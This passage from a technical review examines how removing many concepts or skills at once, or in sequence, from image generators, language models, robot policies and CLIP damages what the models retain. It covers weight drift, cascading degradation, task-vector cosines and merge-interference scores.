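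Removing several concepts together also changes which losses count as collateral. Points for mares and ponies cover 81% of the horse points, so a developer who wants to remove only horses risks damaging the other two. If the developer wants to remove all three, most of that overlap is among the targets and does no unintended harm. The relevant overlap is then between the whole group and the concepts that should stay, such as donkeys and zebras. It could be well below 0.81, since donkeys cover 41% of the horse points and zebras 30%, but Wang and colleagues estimated the coefficient only for one target at a time.

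## Experiments that increase the number of removals

Removing more concepts usually does more damage to the retained ones, but how quickly the damage grows depends heavily on how the removals are combined. Removing twelve concepts one after another can ruin an image generator, while removing the same twelve together does much less damage. In language models, the results range from total collapse within a few dozen removal requests to a decline that levels off. None of these experiments measures the overlap between concept subspaces beforehand and tests whether it predicts the damage from the whole set, though some measure related quantities, such as the similarity of the concepts' names.

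### A hundred concepts at once

Early erasure methods for image generators fine-tuned the model to remove one concept at a time. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), from 2023, can remove dozens of concepts at once with a single closed-form edit. MACE, from 2024, removed up to 100. It starts with a closed-form edit, then trains a small LoRA module for each concept and merges the modules.

Carter (2025), in *ACE*, reviews both methods and notes that later studies found UCE less effective at around 100 concepts. The limit those studies describe is incomplete removal, not collateral damage. Carter also describes an attack that searches for prompts to bring an erased concept back. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) criticizes erasure research for paying little attention to whether a removal survives later fine-tuning. This matters for sequential removal because each new request fine-tunes a model that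 should already have forgotten the earlier targets.

### Twelve concepts, jointly and in sequence

*Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lee, Mai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two ways of combining removals. The researchers used a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned to draw 60 artistic styles and 20 kinds of object, all of which a classifier recognises more than 98% of the time. They removed twelve randomly chosen styles and tested retention on twelve other styles and eight objects. A second experiment removed twelve objects instead.

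The main method, Concept Ablation, trains the model to draw a harmless substitute, called an anchor, whenever a prompt names the target. The sequential version handles each request by training the previously edited model on only the new target. For each request, the joint version starts again from the original weights and trains on all the targets so far.

Accuracy on retained styles and objects was high after one removal request but fell sharply within a few sequential requests, while the targets stayed suppressed. The model no longer produced meaningful pictures after the twelfth request. Removing the concepts jointly preserved the retained ones much better. SculpMem, a newer method designed to remove several concepts, performed much better at first but also collapsed by the twelfth sequential request. Lee and colleagues saw the same pattern when they removed six celebrities, and again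 with a third method on the larger generator SDXL.

The joint version takes more training steps because every new request repeats all the earlier removals. When both versions stopped training at 99% suppression, joint runs for one to six concepts took 300, 400, 800, 700, 1,300 and 2,100 steps. A developer who reruns the joint removal at each of the six requests therefore needs 5,600 steps in total, compared with 2,100 for the sequential version.

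### Weight drift

Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to drift, the distance between the edited weights and the original ones. Drift grew dramatically under sequential removal, but under joint removal it stayed about as large as after removing a single concept. More training doesn't explain the difference, because at six concepts both models had taken 2,100 steps and the sequential one had still drifted much further. This control did not compare retained accuracy.

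Lee and colleagues tried three ways to limit drift: penalising changes to the weights, updating only the weights most important for each removal, and merging models that had each lost one concept. All three reduced drift and improved retention, and merging worked best overall. But concepts of the same kind as the targets (other styles, when the targets were styles) were still retained less well than the rest. Drift is a single number for the whole model, so it can't account for which concepts are damaged.

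How fast drift grows depends on the angles between successive weight updates. Twelve perpendicular updates of equal length produce a drift about 3.5 (√12) times the length of one update. If every pair has a cosine of 0.5, the drift is 8.8 times that length, and if all twelve are parallel, it is 12 times. If the loss is equally curved in every direction, damage grows with the square of the drift. Twelve perpendicular updates then do 12 times the damage of one update, which is exactly additive, while twelve parallel updates do 144 times the damage of one.

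Lee and colleagues do not report these angles for their chains, but they found that separate removals with the same anchor change the weights in highly correlated ways, even when the targets differ. The angle between two updates can therefore depend more on the anchor than on the concepts removed, and comparing the targets' subspaces would not reveal that.

### Cascading degradation

Language models show a similar gap between sequential and joint removal. Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, using TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about fictional authors. Each of five requests removed four authors. The method combined ordinary training on retained text with negative preference optimization (NPO), a form of gradient ascent whose updates weaken as the model forgets.

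Before each removal request, Wuerkaixi and colleagues measured the probability the model still assigned to the answers it was about to lose. Earlier requests had already lowered these probabilities substantially. They argue that the next removal then goes too far because it is applied at full strength to knowledge that has already been weakened. They call this cascading degradation and distinguish it from the ordinary accumulation of losses.

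For a single word, gradient ascent pushes down the correct word's score by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that word. The push is therefore ten times as strong at a probability of 0.5 as at 0.95. Wuerkaixi and colleagues prove that, for a simple classifier, removing a set of examples moves the weights further in the same number of steps if a similar set has already been removed.

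The main experiment removed each group of authors both in sequence and independently from the original model. Learning rates were tuned so that both versions forgot equally well, measured by the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones. Each sequential removal reduced utility more than its independent counterpart, and this extra loss, called positive interference, grew along the sequence. At matched levels of forgetting, removing the same authors jointly also did much less damage than removing them in sequence.

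The experiment doesn't quite match the proposed mechanism, because the proof fixes the number of steps while the experiment fixes the level of forgetting. If earlier requests have already caused some of the forgetting, reaching a given level should take less editing. One possible explanation is that the forgetting score barely changes once the model's answers are wrong, so it may miss how much further a sequential removal suppresses the correct ones.

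The utility score may also exaggerate the interference. It is a harmonic mean of several measures, so the lowest one affects it most. Suppose utility combines two measures that both start at 0.5, and each successive removal lowers the same one by 0.1. Over four removals, the harmonic mean falls from 0.5 to 0.444, 0.375, 0.286 and 0.167. The fourth removal lowers the score by more than twice as much as the first, although both do the same damage to the underlying measure. If each removal were applied separately to the unedited model, each would lower the score by only 0.056.

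Wuerkaixi and colleagues' method, ALKN, subtracts a task vector at each request. It trains that vector toward softer targets when the model has already forgotten part of the material, steers different requests toward different weights, and changes previously edited weights more slowly. After five requests, ALKN lowered the utility of Phi-1.5, a small language model, from 0.524 to 0.453, while the NPO method lowered it to 0.184. In a harder test, ALKN removed three Harry Potter books from Llama-2-7B, and the model's score on general text still fell by 27%.

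### Up to 300 requests

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, tested much longer sequences of removals. They used GPT-4o to write 600 texts containing personal information, imitation copyrighted material and harmful content such as rumours. They trained models on these texts, then removed some of the texts from the models. With plain gradient ascent on Llama-3-8B, a single removal had little effect, but accuracy on both removed and retained texts fell rapidly within 25 sequential requests.

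The retention score is 1 if the edited model performs on retained texts like a model that was never trained on the removed texts. Under gradient ascent, Llama-3-8B's score was 0 by removal request 60, while Qwen3-14B's was 0.68 at request 60, 0.27 at request 120 and 0 at request 180.

Most methods were less destructive and mainly damaged neighbours. After 300 requests with NPO, Llama-3-8B scored only 0.09 on the retained synthetic texts. It still answered 58% of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 66% for a model trained only on the retained texts, and solved 51% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 59%.

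Xu and colleagues' method, FIT, skips passages that repeat earlier requests, chooses a gentler or harsher algorithm for each request, and edits only the quarter of the layers most relevant to it. Retention under FIT fell to 0.88 after 60 requests and 0.71 after 120, then stayed at about 0.7 until request 300. A simpler method, gradient ascent combined with training on retained data, improved from 0.01 at request 60 to 0.48 at request 300, probably because every request also trained the model further on that data.

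The number of removals alone is a poor guide to the damage, even for one method. Xu and colleagues measured a retention of 0.62 for ALKN after 300 requests, but *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026), which proposes a way of projecting successive edits apart, reports that ALKN's utility collapsed within the first few requests on two models. *ICU-Bench* (2026) ran chains of 100 removals on models that handle images and text. Retained accuracy often fell, but unsteadily, and later removals destabilised earlier ones.

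### Four requests on MUSE-News

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, tried to reduce the damage by separating the representations of forgotten and retained texts. They added a step called CLReg to an ordinary unlearning method, and the two run at the same time. For each text to forget, CLReg makes two versions of the final-layer activations by randomly setting some entries to zero. It then trains the model to make these versions more similar to each other and less similar to the activations of retained texts.

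One experiment applied four successive removal requests to a Llama-2-7B model trained on BBC news articles, part of the MUSE-News benchmark. The base method was SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO. The forget score below, which has a maximum of 1, measures progress toward matching a model that never saw the removed articles.

| After request | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained knowledge, SimNPO | 0.475 | 0.406 | 0.414 | 0.298 |
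| Retained knowledge, with CLReg | 0.423 | 0.405 | 0.441 | 0.410 |
| Forget score, SimNPO | 0.556 | 0.807 | 0.801 | 1.000 |
| Forget score, with CLReg | 0.839 | 0.766 | 0.713 | 0.604 |

Between the first and fourth requests, SimNPO lost 37.1% of its retained knowledge, while the version with CLReg lost 3.0%. Tang and Khanna conclude that separation reduces the collateral damage from repeated removal. But neither percentage includes the damage from the first request, which was greater with CLReg.

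As the chain went on, forgetting increased with SimNPO alone and decreased when CLReg was added. After the second request, the two versions had forgotten similar amounts and retained almost the same amount of knowledge (0.406 and 0.405). Much of the difference between 37.1% and 3.0% may therefore come from how much each version forgot at the start and end of the chain. After four requests, Tang and Khanna's combined score for forgetting and retention is similar for both versions (0.460 for SimNPO alone and 0.489 with CLReg).

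A weaker version of CLReg, with the separating term at 0.3 of its normal strength, did far worse than the other two. Its retained knowledge fell to 0.103 after the third request and 0.061 after the fourth. If separation protected retained knowledge in proportion to its strength, this version should have scored between the other two. With only one chain per setting, both this collapse and CLReg's stability at full strength may be due to chance in training.

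Tang and Khanna have better evidence that separation helps with a single removal. On TOFU, they first trained a model only to separate the texts to be forgotten from the retained texts, while preserving the retained ones, and then ran an ordinary unlearning method. The combined score was 0.037 to 0.050 higher than with the same total amount of ordinary unlearning. But the separating stage had already roughly halved a measure of how easily the model reproduces the forgotten text, so it was doing part of the removal.

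### What additive damage would look like

Without interference, the damage from equally harmful removals would rise in a straight line. The table shows this projection for two experiments, extending each one's first-stage loss to all five stages. A stage is one request in Wuerkaixi and colleagues' test of Phi-1.5 and 60 requests in Xu and colleagues' test of Llama-3-8B. The experiments use different utility scores, so losses can be compared only within each experiment.

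| Experiment | Method | Loss after stage 1 | Additive forecast for stage 5 | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuerkaixi and colleagues | NPO with training on retained text | 0.041 | 0.207 | 0.340 |
| | NPO with a penalty for changed outputs | 0.051 | 0.254 | 0.245 |
| | Plain task vectors | 0.041 | 0.206 | 0.227 |
| | ALKN | 0.011 | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| Xu and colleagues | NPO with a penalty for changed outputs | 0.32 | 1 (the maximum) | 0.40 |
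| | ALKN | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| | FIT | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.29 |

In the shorter experiment, seven of the twelve methods lost more than the additive forecast and five lost less. Wuerkaixi and colleagues halved the learning rate after each request to prevent collapse, so keeping it constant would probably have produced a steeper decline. The harmonic mean, by contrast, makes later losses look larger. The forecast also assumes that the first four authors are typical. A proper test would sum the separate losses for all five groups.

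The longer experiment shows much less damage than forecast. The score can't fall below zero, so its decline must slow eventually, but that isn't enough to explain the results. If every 60 requests destroyed the same fraction of what was left, ALKN would end at a retention of 0.33 and FIT at 0.53, compared with the measured 0.62 and 0.71. Both methods restrict their edits more as the chain grows. FIT skips more material as its record of past requests gets longer, and ALKN changes previously edited weights more slowly.

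Losses in the MUSE-News chain are close to additive. SimNPO's second request reduced retained knowledge by 0.069, and three requests at that rate would reduce it by 0.207. The measured loss from the first request to the fourth was 0.177, so the 37.1% decline can be explained without interference between requests.

Collateral damage also need not grow linearly with the number of removals, even if every edit moves the weights by the same amount in the same direction. When Lee and colleagues moved gradually from the original weights of an image generator to the edited ones, pictures of the target stayed the same over a wide range and then changed abruptly. If retained concepts have similar thresholds, several removals may appear harmless before the next one causes a sudden loss.

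### Four causes of a rising curve

More removals use up more dimensions, but this is probably a minor cause of the damage in these experiments. Even if 25 requests each deleted 20 separate dimensions, a random direction would lose only about an eighth of its squared length, which is far less than the collapse under gradient ascent. Removing the same concepts jointly does much less harm, which also suggests that most of the extra damage from sequential removal has another cause.

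When requests overlap, sequential edits can repeatedly push the model in the same direction. Xu and colleagues argue that *n* similar requests produce almost *n* times the same gradient, which suppresses the words they share as well as the knowledge to be removed. When they turned off FIT's filter for repeated passages, retention after 300 requests fell from 0.71 to 0.63. Editing all the layers lowered it to 0.48, and using one fixed algorithm lowered it to 0.07. Repetition therefore seems to matter less than how each edit is done, although the filter catches only very similar passages, so turning it off provides little evidence about milder overlap.

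Wuerkaixi and colleagues compared related and unrelated requests more directly by alternating between news articles and Harry Potter books. Removing a book after a set of articles did less damage than removing two books in a row. When the third request was for news articles again, the older methods degraded significantly. This is consistent with overlap making damage worse, but the number of requests may also have contributed, since removing only news articles had already driven some methods to zero utility by the third or fourth request.

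Drift is the cause with the best experimental support, since several ways of limiting it improved retention. It isn't independent of overlap, because updates that point the same way produce more drift than perpendicular ones. Re-editing partly removed material can also increase drift by making each later update longer. Joint removal avoids most of the drift and all of the re-editing, so comparing it with a sequential chain can't separate their effects. A developer could test the effect of re-editing alone by testing the model on the material to be removed before each request, and stopping the update as soon as the score is low enough.

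*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) notes that each removal request also shrinks the retained data, the examples used to preserve the model's abilities. Some of the later damage may therefore come from having fewer of these examples.

Evidence on overlap with retained concepts still comes mainly from single removals. Lee and colleagues removed the style "Abstractionism" and found that other styles were damaged more the closer their names were to it in the text encoder. This similarity can be measured before the edit, but they tested it as a predictor on only one removal. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) also found that damage stays mostly among related concepts. The exceptions were bell cotes and oboes, which the generator drew poorly to begin with and which were damaged whatever was removed. In a long chain of removals, such fragile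 concepts could fail early even if they overlap with none of the targets.

*On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) studies sequences of removals in image classifiers. It calculates the share of each weight update that lies in a subspace common to the removals, and shows how a later update can cancel part of an earlier one and restore forgotten data. But that share is known only after the update, and the paper uses it to explain failed forgetting, not collateral damage.

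Testing whether overlap predicts damage would require varying overlap while keeping the number of removals fixed. With the 60 styles that Lee and colleagues used, one could remove twelve similar styles from one copy of the model and twelve dissimilar styles from another, both jointly and in sequence, and compare the damage at equal levels of forgetting.

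## Experiments that subtract task vectors

Subtracting task vectors is the simplest way to combine many removals, because it needs no further training once the vectors exist. Early experiments on image classifiers found little collateral damage. This would be expected if the angles between edits determined the damage, since task vectors for different tasks are usually close to perpendicular. In a 2026 study of robot policies, however, subtracting one vector often ruined unrelated skills and subtracting two ruined nearly all of them, although the vectors were almost exactly perpendicular.

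### Forgetting image tasks

Ilharco and colleagues tested negation on CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by matching them with written class names. They fine-tuned it separately on eight tasks, including handwritten digits, traffic signs, satellite photographs and car models, and subtracted each task vector from the original weights. They used ImageNet, a general collection of photographs, as the control. The table gives average accuracy for the largest of their three models.

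| Edit | Target tasks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 75.5% |
| Subtract the task vector | 19.0% | 72.9% |
| Subtract a random vector of the same size | 60.9% | 72.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9% | 16.3% |

The loss on ImageNet is small partly because Ilharco and colleagues chose the largest scale that kept at least 95% of the original ImageNet accuracy. For the same loss of ImageNet accuracy, subtracting the task vector lowered target accuracy by 46 points and subtracting the random vector lowered it by 4, so the direction of the edit matters. Gradient ascent looks much worse in the table, but it had no such limit. When they blended the weights from gradient ascent with the original ones, the trade-off between target and ImageNet accuracy was better than with subtraction.

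Forgetting worked least well for car models, where accuracy fell only to 32%, and for scenes such as churches and towers, where it fell to 51%. Fine-tuning had also improved the model least on these two tasks, and across tasks, larger improvements went with larger drops after subtraction. Both tasks resemble ImageNet, the control task, but this overlap explains little. When Ilharco and colleagues dropped the related ImageNet classes, such as minivans and jeeps in the case of cars, accuracy on cars stayed at 32.0% and accuracy on scenes went from 50.8% to 48.1%.

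Testing on one broad control task can't reveal damage to closely related tasks. The task vectors for handwritten digits and house numbers had one of the largest cosine similarities in the study, but Ilharco and colleagues did not report how subtracting one vector affected performance on the other task.

### Weight disentanglement

Guillermo Ortiz-Jimenez, Alessandro Favero and Pascal Frossard, in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023), defined the condition under which task vectors act separately. A model *f* with starting weights θ₀ has weight disentanglement if, for every input *x* from task *t*,

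*f*(*x*; θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + … + λₙτₙ) = *f*(*x*; θ₀ + λₜτₜ),

and if the output on inputs from none of the tasks doesn't change at all. When this holds for negative scales too, subtracting ten vectors leaves translation untouched, and no removal affects another.

Subtracting one task's vector can change a model's outputs on another task even if the two task vectors are perpendicular. For a small edit, subtracting a task vector τ scaled by λ changes the output on *x* by about −λτ·∇*f*(*x*), where ∇*f*(*x*) is the gradient of that output with respect to the weights. To a first approximation, outputs on other tasks stay the same only if τ is perpendicular to the gradients on those tasks' inputs. Suppose a model has two weights, τ₁ is (1, 0) and τ₂ is (0, 1). If an input from task 2 has the gradient (1, 1), subtracting λτ₁ and subtracting λτ₂ each change its output by about −λ.

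Checking the full disentanglement condition requires running the edited model, so the condition describes a successful edit more than it predicts one. The gradient version needs only the original model and some example inputs. It resembles Hidekel and Raviv's formula, which also multiplies gradients on old inputs by a weight change.

### A bound that depends on the size of the edit

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vector Bases*, prove a limit on the damage from subtracting a single task vector from the pretrained model. With a scale between 0 and 1, the loss on any other task rises by at most

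*LC*(3/2 + ε).

Here *C* is an upper limit on the squared length of the task vectors, ε is the largest absolute cosine between any two of them, and *L* is the largest curvature of the other task's loss near its fine-tuned weights.

This bound falls only from 2.5*LC* to 1.5*LC* when the task vectors are perpendicular instead of identical, so small cosines help little. The bound depends more on the assumption that fine-tuning barely moves the weights, which makes *C* small. Zeng and colleagues rely on this assumption when they conclude that negation will not harm unrelated tasks. In the CLIP models they measured, the task vectors were only 0.33% to 0.65% as long as the pretrained weights.

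The bound is also loose. Suppose the other task's loss is quadratic, with the same curvature in every direction and its minimum at that task's fine-tuned weights. If both task vectors have squared length *C* and the angle between them is θ, subtracting a full vector raises that loss by exactly *LC*(½ + cos θ). This increase is a third of the bound when the vectors are perpendicular and zero when the cosine is −½, so it depends on the sign of the cosine, which the theorem leaves out.

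In a test that added task vectors instead of subtracting them, Zeng and colleagues found that low cosines between the vectors did not prevent a loss of accuracy. When they mixed in vectors that were nearly perpendicular to the rest but much longer, average accuracy fell from about 71% to between 60% and 62%.

When several concepts are removed, the same reasoning depends on the length of the combined edit. If ten perpendicular vectors of equal length are each divided by √10, their sum has the same length as one of the original vectors, so the bound hardly rises. The robot study tested this kind of scaling.

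### Ten robot skills

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, applied negation to robot policies. They are a different team from the Wang and colleagues who studied image generators. These policies take camera images and a written instruction and output the movements of a robot arm. Their main policy, MergeVLA, has about 1.4 billion weights and can do all ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal, a simulated benchmark. They computed each skill's task vector from an expert fine-tuned from a common starting model, but subtracted it from the multitask policy instead of from that starting model.

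The edited policy attempted each of the ten tasks 20 times. Every movement changes what the camera sees next, so small errors can build up until the task fails. Wang and colleagues counted a skill as suppressed if the policy succeeded at most 20% of the time. If the target was suppressed, they called the result separation when the other nine skills averaged at least 40% success, and collapse when they didn't. If the target was not suppressed, they called it resistant. The "others kept" columns below give average success on the other nine skills as a share of the unedited policy's success.

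| Subtracted skill | Result | Target success | Others kept | Chosen scale | Others kept, held-out trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open middle drawer | Separation | 0% | 44% | 0.75 | 78% |
| Wine bottle on cabinet | Separation | 0% | 64% | 1.0 | 65% |
| Bowl in top drawer | Separation | 5% | 51% | 1.0 | 48% |
| Push plate to stove | Separation | 0% | 65% | 1.0 | 65% |
| Cream cheese in bowl | Separation | 15% | 64% | 1.25 | 4% |
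| Bowl on stove | Resistant | 100% | 44% | | |
| Bowl on cabinet | Resistant | 30% | 10% | | |
| Turn on stove | Resistant | 100% | 37% | | |
| Bowl on plate | Collapse | 0% | 0% | | |
| Wine bottle on rack | Collapse | 0% | 0% | | |

Five of the ten edits selectively suppressed the target skill, three failed to suppress it, and two destroyed all ten skills. The three that failed still did substantial damage to other skills. For example, subtracting the vector for putting the bowl on the stove left that skill at 100% but cut the other nine to 44% of their original level.

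Wang and colleagues then chose a scale for each of the five separation skills, in principle the smallest that brought the target's success to zero, and repeated the test from 20 new starting positions. All five targets stayed at 0%. The other skills kept 52% of their original success on average, ranging from 78% to 4%, and four of the five edits reduced at least one of them to zero.

Much of that range comes from the choice of scale. When the scale of the middle-drawer edit was reduced from 1 to 0.75, the percentage kept rose from 44% to 78%. When the scale of the cream-cheese edit was raised to 1.25 to remove the last 15% of successes, the percentage kept fell from 64% to 4%. The cosine between two vectors doesn't depend on scale, so it could not have predicted either change.

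Losing the target skill doesn't explain the damage either. A policy trained without the middle-drawer task succeeded in 95.6% of trials on the other nine tasks. The unedited policy succeeded in 93.3%, which fell to 73.9% after subtraction. Subtraction also doesn't seem to erase the skill. After 250 steps of retraining on the drawer task, the edited policy was back at 85%, while a model that had never learned the task was still at 0%.

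The results don't contradict the bound in *Task Vector Bases*. The robot task vectors are about 4% as long as the policy's weights, roughly ten times the proportion in CLIP, so *C* is not small. The bound also applies to loss, which predicted success poorly in these trials. Subtracting the drawer vector raised the error on recorded demonstrations by 0.09 and left the success rate on a control skill at 90%. Adding the vectors for two skills raised that error by only 0.05, but success on the same control skill fell to 0%.

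### Why the cosines predict so little

The cosines between the ten task vectors, computed on the vision and language weights that carry about 97% of the vectors' squared length, range from 0.003 to 0.018, so every pair is within about one degree of perpendicular. Across the 56 ordered pairs of the eight skills outside the collapse group, the rank correlation between cosine and damage was −0.03. The cosines vary too little to show whether a cosine of 0.2 would matter, but the results do show that subtracting nearly perpendicular vectors can cause anything from no damage to total loss.

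Comparing groups of tasks leads to the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues tested four skills in each of LIBERO's three other suites. The mean cosine was between 0.0132 and 0.0142 in all four suites, but success on the skills the model was meant to keep ranged from 5.8% to 61.7%.

| Suite | Targets suppressed | Success on other skills, all edits | Success on other skills, suppressing edits only |
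|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 7 of 10 | 37.7% | 41% |
| Spatial | 1 of 4 | 61.7% | 0% |
| Object | 3 of 4 | 5.8% | 3% |
| Long-horizon | 2 of 4 | 11.7% | 3% |

The 61.7% average is misleadingly high because two of the four Spatial edits left the policy almost unchanged, even on the target skill. The only Spatial edit that suppressed its target also reduced the other three skills to zero. The last column leaves out edits that failed to remove anything. In that column, Goal differs clearly from the other three suites, and the cosines still don't explain why.

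Wang and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from shared behaviour. All the Object tasks involve picking something up and putting it in a basket, and the long tasks share intermediate steps. The researchers didn't measure this overlap, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

Some skills are more fragile than others. In a preliminary test of four skills, the skill being scored accounts for about 92% of the variance in success across the 12 pairs of different skills. Success at putting the bowl on the stove stayed at 90% or above whichever of the other three vectors was subtracted, while success at putting the bowl in the top drawer always fell to zero. Subtracting a random vector of the same size as the middle-drawer vector affected the four skills similarly, leaving the stove task at 95% and the top-drawer task at only 40%. One random edit might therefore have predicted more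 of the damage than all the pairwise cosines. Cosines are also symmetric, so they can't explain why subtracting the middle-drawer vector cut the wine-bottle task from 100% to 15%, while subtracting the wine-bottle vector cut the middle-drawer task only to 70%.

Wang and colleagues also tried a functional measure. They took a small step along the planned edit and divided the shift in the policy's hidden states on the target's inputs by the average shift on other inputs. Among the ten Goal skills, this ratio had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how well the target was suppressed. The ratio didn't predict whether the other skills survived. On the Spatial suite, the one target that could be suppressed had the lowest ratio.

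These results rule out only one summary of the geometry, the cosine between edits. A cosine treats all the weights as one long list, which is cruder than comparing subspaces layer by layer. If two edits to a layer write to the same output direction but respond to perpendicular input directions, their cosine is zero even though their output subspaces are identical. Wang and colleagues did not compute principal angles within layers, which could reveal such overlap.

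The three groups of skills may not be stable, because the main table uses one training run per expert. When Wang and colleagues trained the middle-drawer expert three times, subtracting the resulting vectors at full scale left success on the target skill at 0%, 70% and 5%. By their own definition, the second run would count as resistant. Retention on five other skills also varied, from 45% to 73%. Two other policies, OpenVLA-7B and π0.5, gave broadly similar results on LIBERO-Goal. Subtraction reduced success to zero on every target skill those policies could already perform reliably, while the other skills averaged 51% and 55%. All the trials took place in simulation.

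### Subtracting two or more skills

To remove several skills at once, Wang and colleagues added the task vectors and divided the sum by the square root of the number of vectors, which kept the combined edit about as long as a single vector. Subtracting the middle-drawer and wine-bottle skills together reduced success to zero on those two skills and to 10% on the remaining ones. Subtracting three, four or five skills reduced success to zero on every skill, even though the scale on each vector had fallen to as low as 0.45.

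Subtracting both vectors does much more damage than the sum of their separate losses. Subtracting the middle-drawer vector alone at a scale of 0.7 left three other skills at 75% on average, and subtracting the wine-bottle vector alone at 0.8 left three others at 82%. If these losses simply added, just under 60% would remain, but subtracting both at a scale of 0.71 left 10%. The comparison is rough because the sets of scored skills differ, but it suggests interference of around 50 percentage points between two almost perpendicular vectors.

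Measuring success rates may explain part of this. As with the image generators whose pictures changed abruptly, a policy may still succeed after either edit alone but fail after both, even if the underlying errors simply add up. Uneven curvature could also make perpendicular edits interfere, as in the earlier example with curvatures of 1 and 100, and the audit can't distinguish between these explanations.

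Subtracting a second pair of vectors together caused an even sharper drop. Subtracting the bowl-on-stove vector alone left the bowl-on-stove skill at 100%, and subtracting the top-drawer vector alone left it at 90%. Subtracting both at full scale reduced it and the other three skills tested to zero. The size of the combined edit may be enough to explain the collapse, because it is about 1.4 times as long as a single vector, and single vectors subtracted at a scale of 1.5 also destroyed every skill tested.

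Subtracting the task vectors one after another, such as the drawer vector and then the wine-bottle vector, gives exactly the same weights as subtracting their sum, because they all come from experts trained beforehand. Wang and colleagues report that sequential subtraction at full scale also caused total collapse, but this is not independent evidence. Order would matter only if they had trained new experts from the edited policy.

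They also tried two ways of making the vectors for the first pair more orthogonal. One projected each vector away from the subspace of the skills to keep, and the other made the two vectors exactly orthogonal to each other. At full scale, both methods reduced success on the two targets and the one control to zero. At half scale, success on the control stayed at 100%, but the model still succeeded at the targets in 15% to 40% of trials.

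This failure is not very surprising, because when two vectors have a cosine of about 0.01, making them perpendicular removes only about 0.01% of one vector's squared length. The projected edit is therefore almost the same as the original. The control task, bowl-on-stove, was also the sturdiest of the four skills in the preliminary test. The scale was tuned for the single edits, but the projected pairs had only two settings. A scale between 0.5 and 1 might have separated the targets from the control better.

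### Conflicting signs and shared data

Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CATA*, removed a series of ImageNet classes from CLIP models. Accuracy on a class fell after it was removed but partly recovered after later removals. They attribute the recovery to conflicting signs, where one task vector would raise a weight that another would lower.

CATA computes every task vector from the original model and keeps only the 30% of entries with the largest magnitudes. For each weight, it adds up the entries from all the requests so far to find the dominant sign, then averages only the entries with that sign. It scales the result by 0.7 and applies it to the original model. Across five requests, Lin and colleagues report accuracy near zero on the forgotten classes and better overall retention than with fine-tuning, gradient ascent or a method called LIP.

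Perpendicular vectors can have many such conflicts. The edits (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of zero, but they agree on the first weight and cancel on the second. CATA would combine them into (1, 0), which keeps half of each edit's squared length. Parallel edits have no conflicts. If Lin and colleagues are right about the cause, overlap between targets can help those targets stay forgotten, even when overlap with a retained skill does harm.

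The main comparison for CATA doesn't isolate the effect of its sign rule. CATA averages entries where a plain sum would add them, so the total edit grows more slowly as requests accumulate. That slower growth alone could protect the retained classes. Testing the sign rule would require comparing CATA with a plain sum of the same vectors, scaled to the same length as CATA's edit.

*Interference-Aware Multi-Task Unlearning* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a different kind of composed removal, in vision models that perform several tasks on each image. A developer might want such a model to forget who is in a photograph but still recognise what the person is doing. The paper uses gradients instead of task vectors. In its experiments, unlearning methods designed for a single task reduced performance on the retained data by as much as 25%.

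They also derive how the loss on a retained example would change if the model were retrained without the forgotten data. To first order, the change is

ρ *g*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*_f,

where ρ is the amount of forgotten data relative to retained data, *g* is the gradient on the retained example, *g*_f is the average gradient on the forgotten data, and *H* is the matrix of curvatures of the retained loss. Perpendicular gradients don't make this zero unless the curvature happens to cooperate. With curvatures of 1 and 100, the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) give 0.99ρ, almost as much as the 1.01ρ from two identical gradients (1, 1). The inverse of *H* appears because retraining moves the weights furthest in the directions where the retained loss is flattest.

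The formula describes ideal retraining, so it gives the loss that even perfect removal would cause and excludes the extra damage from an approximate method. Huang and colleagues still use it to motivate an editing method that keeps the updates for different tasks in nearly orthogonal subspaces and removes the part of each forgetting gradient that lies along the retained gradients. Compared with the strongest alternative, the method reduced their main error score by 30.3% when the model had to forget an image for every task, and by 52.9% when it had to forget the image for only some tasks.

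## Correlational studies of merged models

Most of the data on how task vectors interact comes from merging. Researchers have tested hundreds of merged combinations, whereas the removal experiments covered ten image concepts or 56 ordered pairs of robot skills. The merging results still conflict, with some studies finding that merges go wrong when the changes to the weights overlap, some that overlap helps, and some that the angles between task vectors predict almost nothing. Part of the disagreement arises because the studies define success differently.

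### Overlap between changes to the same layer

Gargiulo, Crisostomi and colleagues (2024), in *Task Singular Vectors*, compare task vectors layer by layer. Fine-tuning on task *i* changes a layer's weight matrix by Δᵢ, and a singular value decomposition splits this change into components:

Δᵢ = *U*ᵢΣᵢ*V*ᵢᵀ.

Each component has an input direction (a column of *V*ᵢ), an output direction (a column of *U*ᵢ) and a strength (an entry of Σᵢ). When an activation has a part along the input direction, the component writes along the output direction.

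To score the interference between tasks, they place the output directions of all the tasks side by side in one matrix, *U*, and the input directions in another, *V*. The matrix *U*ᵀ*U* then lists the cosines between all the output directions. Directions from the same task are perpendicular, so subtracting the identity matrix *I* leaves only the cosines between different tasks. The score combines these with the corresponding cosines for the inputs and with the strengths:

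‖(*U*ᵀ*U* − *I*) Σ (*V*ᵀ*V* − *I*)‖₁,

where the bars stand for a norm, a measure of the matrix's overall size.

Suppose two tasks each change a layer by a single component of strength 1. If the cosine is 0.5 both between their output directions and between their input directions, each task contributes 0.25 to the score. If either pair of directions is perpendicular, the score is zero. The norm discards signs, so two identical changes get the same score as two exactly opposite ones.

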